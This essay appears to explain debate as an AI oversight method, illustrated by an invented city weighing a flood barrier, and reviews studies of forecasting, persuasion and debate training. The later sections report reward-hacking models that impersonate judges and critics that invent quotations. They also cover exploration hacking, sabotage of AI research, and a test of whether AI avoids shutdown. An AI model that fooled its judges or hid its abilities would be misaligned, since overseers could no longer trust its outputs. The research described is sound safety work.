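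The participants also searched for cruxes, which in this project meant questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change people's forecasts for 2100. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

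In the invented city, the result of the test piles matters to both advisers but won't, on average, bring their estimates closer. They agreed on an 80% chance of a pass but not on what it would mean, so their estimates for the barrier were 68% and 35%, a gap of 33 points. If the piles pass, the gap will grow to 40 points (80% against 40%), and if they fail, it will shrink to 5 (20% against 15%). The average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33 points, the same as the current gap.

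If two people agree on how likely each test result is, and the same person remains more optimistic whatever the result, the expected gap between their estimates never changes. Suppose instead that the advisers agree on what the test means, giving the barrier a 72% chance if the piles pass and 32% if they fail, but one gives the piles a 90% chance of passing and the other 7.5%. Their overall estimates are still 68% and 35%, but now they will agree completely once they see the result. The advisers should therefore look for early measurements on which they expect different results.

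Such measurements were hard to find for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI in the near term but disagreed about extinction. In the 2023 project, the questions that would change each group's forecasts were mostly different. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, didn't seem to be a strong crux.

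The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Advisers in the invented city could likewise agree that the sea will eventually overwhelm the dikes but disagree about whether it will happen in the next 38 years, which is what the council needs to know.

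Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Splitting an argument into steps won't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the two sides can agree that every step is plausible and still disagree about how far to trust the conclusion.

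These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that argument will lead opponents to agree, but in Debate the debaters have to convince a third person rather than each other, and that person may have no view to defend. Neither project measured whether reading the exchanges would have improved a neutral person's forecasts, and nobody could yet score forecasts of extinction by 2100.

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but some said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds. When they disagreed, they could run a new experiment, which people arguing about the year 2100 mostly can't do.

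### How the forecasts have turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The percentages below are the chances the groups gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
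|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

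Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts, which can be calculated without any argument, was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though there is no evidence that it beat the trend formula either.

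The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risks by 2100. This is a problem for a trainer who wants to identify the better long-range adviser by its record on early indicators. The experts, who were gloomier about AI, did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, but four closely related questions are too few to settle a dispute about extinction. Many more questions will resolve in 2030.

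The resolved questions covered only a few years, and studies of longer forecasts give further reason for caution. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts on politics and economics did worse than simple statistical rules. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts extended further ahead on subjects where expertise hadn't helped even with the shorter forecasts.

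So the length of a forecast isn't all that matters. Sea level changes slowly and physics constrains it, so an expert adviser may still be able to give a useful forecast for year 38. Forecasting whether a future council will pay for the barrier's upkeep in year 25 looks more like forecasting borders. This comparison is an inference, because Tetlock and colleagues studied world politics, not coasts or city budgets.

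### Arguing about strategy

Management researchers have studied arguments about plans since the 1960s. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Richard Mason contrasted two ways to challenge a plan. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, one side defends the plan and the other defends a counterplan based on opposing assumptions, and both sides interpret the same data.

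If one adviser in the invented city argues for the barrier and the other argues for the dikes, both from the same tide records, they are using dialectical inquiry. If the second adviser only attacks the barrier, he is a devil's advocate. Mason tried dialectical inquiry with the managers of an abrasives company, who found that it exposed hidden assumptions. But he had no comparison group, so any other method that made the managers spend time on the plan might have exposed as much.

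*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports a controlled comparison of groups of business students who analysed a case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or a discussion aimed at consensus. Both forms of argument led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, which fits the experience of Barnes and colleagues, whose honest debaters did better when they could make their own case as well as attack their opponent's.

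In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on both methods. He found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's advice alone, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

In Schweiger and colleagues' study, a better recommendation is one that readers rated more highly. Nobody carried out the students' strategies to see whether the company prospered. The ratings are therefore a form of foresight approval, with the same weaknesses. A group that spent its time answering objections will probably write a plan that mentions more risks, and a rater may reward that even if the plan would work no better. If the students and the raters share a mistaken belief about the industry, a plan based on that belief can score well.

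Even so, the council can check an assumption that a group has written down. If the debate in the invented city reveals that the case for the barrier depends on interest rates staying below 3%, the council has learned something useful, whether or not the final recommendation is right. The experiments are better evidence that arguing brings out assumptions than that it leads to successful plans.

Students in the groups that argued were less satisfied and accepted their groups' decisions less readily than students in the consensus groups. That could matter for a barrier, because councillors who lost a bitter debate about it in year 1 may later have to vote for its upkeep.

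### Models that have read the same documents

Researchers can use AI models to test whether discussion makes forecasts more accurate, at least for questions that resolve soon. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Each question came with up to 30 documents from before the answer was known. Three copies of one small OpenAI model each made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, then forecast again.

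Choi, Zhu and Li proved in *Debate or vote* (2026) that, under certain assumptions, discussion among models with identical information doesn't raise their expected accuracy. The forecasts form a martingale, a sequence whose next value is, on average, equal to its current one. Suppose each copy of a model gives "yes" a weight of 6 and "no" a weight of 4, so it answers "yes" 60% of the time. It then adds 1 to the weight of whichever answer it receives from another copy. Its probability of answering "yes" rises to 7/11, or 63.6%, if it receives a "yes", and falls to 6/11, or 54.5%, if it receives a "no". Since it receives a "yes" 60% of the time, its average probability after the exchange is 0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%, the same as before.

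The proof treats each answer as a vote. It doesn't model one copy reading another's reasoning and noticing a mistake, which is how Debate is supposed to help. The theorem therefore explains why agreement among copies is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that argument is useless when both sides have the same information. An opponent that has read the same soil survey as the barrier's advocate can still point to a page the judge hasn't seen.

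Li and colleagues tried to make discussion more informative by giving the copies different evidence. All three copies saw the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, and the researchers divided the rest among them. To explain why this should help, they assume that a share s of each copy's error comes from the common documents and the remainder from its private ones. If the two kinds of error vary equally and are independent, the correlation between two copies' errors is

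s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

This value is 1 when the copies share everything and 0.5 when s is one half. When s is 80%, it is still 0.94, so a small amount of private evidence makes little difference. Documents about the same question overlap, and Li and colleagues accept that the formula is approximate.

The table gives the Brier score, where lower is better, and how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

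| Method | Brier score | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers once | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary discussion with the same documents | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Divided documents, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Divided documents, copies exchange forecasts without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| All documents shared, copies exchange forecasts and reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Divided documents, copies exchange forecasts and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
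| The same with a third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Exchanging reasons made a large difference. Copies that saw only each other's numbers did slightly worse than copies that didn't communicate. A third round also made the forecasts worse, and Li and colleagues think that by then the copies were just converging.

The benefit of dividing the documents is less certain. Li and colleagues say that most of the gain from discussion disappears when the documents are not divided, but the score with all the documents shared was still 0.193. Over three runs, their full method averaged 0.189 instead of 0.178, and its score typically varied by 0.009 between runs. The difference between sharing and dividing the documents could therefore be mostly luck. Discussion improved the average score of all three models they tested, though only slightly for the weakest.

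The final forecast gave more weight to copies with more extreme probabilities. This worked well because 94.7% of the most extreme quarter of forecasts were on the right side of 50%, compared with 62.7% of the least extreme quarter. The same rule would be dangerous in training, since a debater could gain influence by exaggerating its probabilities.

Private evidence also creates a problem in Debate that doesn't arise when copies cooperate. If only the barrier's advocate has read the soil survey, it can leave out any mention of the soft clay, and its opponent can't object. The council could give the advisers different documents for a first forecast, then let each read the other's files before the debate begins. Their first estimates would be less alike, and each could still check the other's claims.

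### Asking a model what could change its forecast

Before paying for studies, the council would like to know which facts could change the advisers' conclusions. The cheapest method is to ask them, but Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models are bad at answering this question.

The researchers define a crux differently from the AI risk project, as a factual question on which a model's own forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They had models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A model then compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the facts on which each pair disagreed. The researchers compared these with the cruxes that a model had predicted beforehand, treating two cruxes as the same if answering one would settle the other.

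The cruxes were sorted into groups with the same meaning. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Results this far below chance mean that the predicted cruxes were mostly about different things from the actual ones. Before one game, for example, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

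Asking the model for more specific cruxes closed only about a third of the gap. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance, but for the basketball games it still missed most of what the full set of forecasts revealed. Three other model families showed the same pattern.

These results call for caution because the experiments relied mostly on small models, and the one that predicted the Metaculus cruxes hadn't seen the web pages behind the forecasts. Every crux also counted equally, so a model might have missed many trivial ones while finding the few that mattered. CruxBench, a separate test, scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits on it, only slightly better than the 0.007 bits scored by a baseline that picked the time of the answer at random.

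In the invented city, the council could ask for the same forecast nine times and look for facts on which the answers differ. If four assume the harbour will need dredging every year and five assume it won't, a silt survey is probably worth paying for. But this method can't reveal an assumption that all nine forecasts share, such as a low figure for sea-level rise. An opponent that has to defend the opposite plan, as in dialectical inquiry, has more reason to question that shared assumption.

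Reber and colleagues tested only forecasts of single events, where two answers can be compared by a number. They leave open how to find the cruxes of a plan or a report, which may have no such number.

### AI forecasters and human forecasters

The value of debate also depends on how well the advisers forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews early comparisons between AI and human forecasters. Some researchers claimed in 2024 that AI systems could forecast almost as well as superforecasters, but their tests were too small, included events already covered in the models' training data, or let later news into the search results.

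A more careful test that summer, ForecastBench, used questions whose answers nobody knew yet. The superforecasters' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues add that later reasoning models did clearly better than earlier ones in another series of tests. Developers have replaced the 2024 models several times since, so these two-year-old scores probably understate what the advisers could do now.

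Performance also varied by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions. Without news, the models correctly answered 84% to 88% of geopolitics questions but only 40% to 56% of finance questions. Adding up to ten news extracts per question improved some results and worsened others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. These differences are large enough to matter, even though each subject had only 25 questions and differences of a few points would mean little.

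The models' explanations suggest why news can make their forecasts worse. One model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer to yes after reading headlines that said such a rise was likely. A debater could exploit this weakness in an AI judge by quoting alarming recent articles about floods. The opponent would then have to remind the judge of the longer record of flooding.

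All of these tests used questions that resolved within months, so they can't show whether AI advisers forecast well 38 years ahead. None of the experiments has shown that arguing makes people or models more accurate at that distance, or that it leads opponents to agree. The council can more reasonably expect to learn facts it didn't have and to discover which assumptions each plan depends on. It can then pay for a soil test or a silt survey before it votes. Even if both sides argue very well, the debate may not help it predict the rest, such as whether councils in year 25 will still pay for upkeep.

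## Training debaters without teaching them to fool the judge

A council can learn from a debate between advisers who only want to win, as long as winning mostly requires being right. This condition is harder to meet in training, because if some incorrect arguments win, the model will learn to make them. Gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking.

Suppose an adviser in the invented city writes draft cases for a plan, and the judge scores each draft out of 10. Sound drafts make up 60% and score 8. Another 30% have a flaw that the judge notices, and score 3. The last 10% have a flaw that the judge misses because of a confident promise about upkeep, and score 10. The adviser submits whichever draft the judge scores highest.

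| Drafts to choose from | Judge's average score | Chance that the submitted draft is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 60% |
| 2 | 7.9 | 72% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 59% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 35% |
| 20 | 9.8 | 12% |

With two drafts to choose from, the adviser mostly weeds out bad work, but with twenty it can nearly always submit one that makes a promise about upkeep. Training works differently but pushes in the same direction. A trainer can always see the judge's scores, but filling in the last column requires knowing which drafts are sound. The city's trainer doesn't know that, and would see the score rise to 9.8 and conclude that the adviser was improving.

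### Mathematics with an answer key

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both curves in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. They did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. They had the correct answers but, except in one comparison run, used them only for measurement.

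In the runs without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes, which kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

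In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued that it was wrong. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is small, and debate took more training steps to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. The result is also more encouraging than Guan and Hou's trial, in which much smaller models hardly learned to debate.

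### What the critic learned

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, critics used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

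They acknowledge that a word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. In the invented city, a critic with 150 words can say that a soil sample came from the wrong side of the harbour, but can hardly explain why a storm model underestimates surges.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. Critics began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal greatly improved accuracy, bringing it close to what the stronger judge had achieved without one. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

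A judge of flood forecasts is more like the weakened judge, because it can't work out the answer alone. But a rebuttal can expose an invented quotation only because the judge can check the quotation against the solution. A judge of flood forecasts has no such check when a critic invents a reason why a future council will neglect the barrier.

A solver can improve in training even when the critic is dishonest. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work led by Wells, in which solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate even though critics were winning with spurious objections. This could happen if the judge still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a right answer is still twice as likely to be accepted, so the solver still has a reason to be right. But a council that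 relied on those verdicts would reject 80% of good plans.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this division of labour. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that the critics fell short of this ideal.

Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the reward overrode the instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This was a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one that has only been told to give wrong answers.

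In another, less reassuring experiment, the team used the correct answers to train a critic, first to recognise whether solutions were right and then to convince the judge of the truth. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions well, but its ability to convince the judge improved only slowly. If a model can recognise that a proof is wrong and still struggle to persuade a judge who could check it, an adviser who expects the gates to silt up may have an even harder time, because the judge can't yet check that prediction.

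### Whether the opponent needs training

Training two players is expensive, so it would help if an untrained critic worked well enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models, using best-of-N selection, the procedure from the drafts example. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both chose their best moves from larger samples.

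One study used 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this judge hacking, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the formal proofs, a critique also reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver think for longer helped more than debate.

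Choosing better critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. The group calls this result inconclusive because its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit. The critic models also couldn't reason in private, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because, in their early runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, since choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts only mild pressure on the critic, while thousands of training steps would give a solver time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. In a debate about a plan, a fixed critic that never examines upkeep would also let the barrier's advocate learn to hide every problem there.

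### When one critique is enough

A critic that isn't trying to win can still help a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the solver. They measured how well the judge identified both right and wrong solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher with debate than when it heard only from the solver, though one of these gains halved when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairs showed no gain.

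A pair succeeded only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge gpt-oss-20B often did not check. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases after hearing only from the solver, but in only 31% after a full debate, when it often summarised the critic's testimony instead.

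The team's June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics. The table gives some of its scores.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critique and rebuttals | Critique only | Solver argues alone | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
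| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |

Rebuttals added almost nothing to a single critique. In the last row, the judge does better with debate than with a solver who argues alone, but does just as well reading only the solution. For both mathematics pairs, one-sided argument made the judge worse, so a city that can't afford a critic might do better reading its adviser's plan than listening to the adviser defend it.

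This doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that rebuttals helped their weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics, which were free to agree, so there was probably less bluffing to rebut. They say they didn't measure the value of rebuttals in training.

A judge who relies on a good critic can also be misled by the critic's mistakes. For the larger Qwen pair, one measure of the judge's accuracy was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that gap. But all these judges came from the same model families as their critics, so they may have missed the same errors.

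### People as judges

People might be harder or easier to fool than small models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people and small models to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing for one statement. Each judge recorded which statement seemed right before the debate, so the researchers could separate the effect of the argument from prior knowledge.

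People were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among people who heard from a single adviser, who could argue for either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Small open models did worse, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

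The title overstates the contrast. The people started almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random second answers would have raised their average by that much. They also had far more room to improve than the larger models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped after the debates but was still much higher than theirs. The study provides stronger evidence that argument can correct people than that people make better judges.

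An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims on which people already had strong views. In it, 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

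The single adviser did the most harm to people with mainstream beliefs, who abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser but only 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over a single adviser was smaller and may have been due to chance. Models told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, higher than the human judges in this study.

Neither study found that people's confidence closely matched their accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the judges' confidence had a Brier score of 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% confidence every time. High confidence was more informative in Carro and colleagues' study, where people who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but this covered only 27.6% of the judgments. A trainer could discard the rest, but would then learn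 nothing from most debates.

Another option is to use several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's independent verdicts and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss their verdicts brought no further improvement, and requiring panels of identical models to reach a consensus made the panels worse. The invented city should therefore collect its judges' verdicts before they talk to each other.

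A judge who can consult other sources still needs an opposing debater. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language, then had them research the answers online. The freelancers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Research questions suggested by GPT-4 did not help overall. The study didn't test multi-round debate, but council staff asked to verify an adviser's report may become overconfident in the same way.

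### Style, length and persuasion

Training teaches debaters to use whatever persuades the judge, so it matters how much judges respond to things other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In some versions, one side used jargon, longer speeches, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to a first impression. These changes moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

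A shift of that size could reverse the incentive in a close contest. If an honest adviser would win 54% of plain debates, an opponent using such techniques would cut that to about 45%, and training would then favour the opponent.

But the experiment probably makes debate look weaker than it is. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the other side couldn't point out the jargon or the fallacy, which a trained opponent would have a reason to do. On the other hand, the researchers kept only changes that had swayed at least one of six AI models, and training would search for persuasive changes far more thoroughly.

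AI systems are already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which several current models and various groups of people tried to persuade volunteers about British policies. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved volunteers' agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. The models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

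Speed and volume seem to explain most of the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the human debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Kenton and colleagues' word limits restrained a critic that was fooling an AI judge, so limiting length may help with both human and AI judges.

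Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information, and measured changes in opinion about policies that have no correct answer, so a volunteer who was persuaded wasn't necessarily misled. The volunteers also heard from only one side. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about who would win a debate between two equally persuasive models, but it does suggest that a council shouldn't rely on its own scepticism when it hears from only one of them.

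### What carries over to a plan

Training with an opponent should help most with the parts of a plan that resemble these tasks. An adviser may add up construction costs wrongly, misquote the soil survey or write contradictory specifications for the gates. A critic can name the error in a sentence, and the judge can check it. Training that penalizes such errors would be worthwhile even if it didn't improve the forecasts.

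The experiments leave out what makes forecasts hard to judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, and every dispute concerned one final answer that was either right or wrong. They warn that where no such answer exists, persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones. Rahman and colleagues deliberately removed claims whose truth depended heavily on the date. Elasky and colleagues name long-horizon planning as an intended use but don't claim that their results extend to it. One of their two conditions is that the judge checks what the critic says, which a judge can't yet do for claims about upkeep in year 25.

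A failed experiment by Kenton and colleagues is also relevant to the choice between a barrier and dikes. They showed the judge two solutions, without a critic, and rewarded the one it preferred. The solver learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness.

A trainer without an answer key can still watch for signs that debaters are hacking the judge. In the mathematics runs, anyone who read the solutions could see the impersonations, and the judge's responses were getting noticeably shorter. But responses also shrank in runs with the weakened judge where debate was helping, so shorter responses alone don't prove hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, which takes no part in training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This could reveal tricks that work only on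 the judge used in training, but not errors that both models share, and it might miss multi-step reward hacking.

### Old plans with their outcomes withheld

A closer test would use plans and forecasts whose results are already known. Researchers could collect only the documents that officials had when they chose a flood defence, a railway or a dam. Judges would estimate the probability of success before and after reading a debate. The researchers would train the debaters on the judges' verdicts alone, as the city must, and from time to time compare those verdicts with the real results. They could then draw both curves for plans. If accuracy started to fall after a certain amount of training, the city's trainer would have some idea of when to stop.

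The most obvious difficulty is again that the results may be in the model's training data, especially for a plan that ran from 1988 to 2026. Changing the names helps only if the model can't recognise the project from its size, cost and coastline. Researchers can ask the model how each project turned out without showing it any documents, and drop those it gets right. But even if the model can't recall a particular barrier, its training data covers how fast the sea rose and how interest rates moved after 1988, which no adviser knew in 1988. Forecasts that resolve after the training data ends avoid this problem, but they cover only months or a few years.

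People who know the result can also bias the test. Liu and colleagues cite research in which even trained judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A researcher who knows that a barrier failed because of silt will tend to include the silt survey and leave out forty other reports that seemed just as important at the time. Someone who doesn't know the result should therefore choose the documents and write the question.

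The choice of cases matters just as much. Suppose half of 100 old harbour projects failed, and official inquiries left good records of 40 of the failures, but only 10 of the successes are as well documented. A judge who always predicts failure will be right about 80% of the recorded projects and 50% of all of them, and debaters trained on these records will learn that predicting failure wins debates. It would be better to start from a complete list, such as every project that a government approved in certain years, and report how many had to be left out.

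The test would also need many cases. Suppose judges are right about 60% of plans without a debate and 67% with one, a gain like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study. If different people judge the plans with and without a debate, the researchers need about 380 independent plans in each group before the gain is twice its standard error. Plans whose outcomes depend on the same event, such as those for ten harbours that all survived because one storm missed them, are not independent.

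Finally, the researchers would have to limit how often they use the results. If they keep adjusting the rules and choosing whichever trained model does best on the old plans, the outcomes become part of the reward, and accuracy on those plans is no longer a fair measure. They should set aside some plans for a single check at the end.

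## Acting on a verdict before the outcome is known

Suppose tests on old plans show that a trained pair of debaters and their judge are right 99% of the time, and the invented city's council now has a verdict in favour of the barrier. If the council follows the verdict and the barrier turns out badly, it can't replace the barrier next winter, as it could a pump. It needs to know how much to rely on a low error rate when making a single decision, and whether it has better choices than building at once or not at all.

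### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument rests on four claims:

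1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε′.
3. While the agent is at work, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 fails if a debater deliberately holds back. Training can only strengthen arguments that a debater tries, so a model could keep a strong counterargument hidden by never using it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back. But nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they call a major gap.

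For claim 2, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process that is impractical to run, in which the debaters develop every possible argument and a judge rules on every branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process's answers have to be mostly true. The second condition is harder to meet for the barrier, because the judge may be too optimistic about upkeep. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased on such questions. The council's question is not about AI research, and it involves value judgements. Their protocol also gives no answer when an argument is too fragile, as the argument for the barrier may be.

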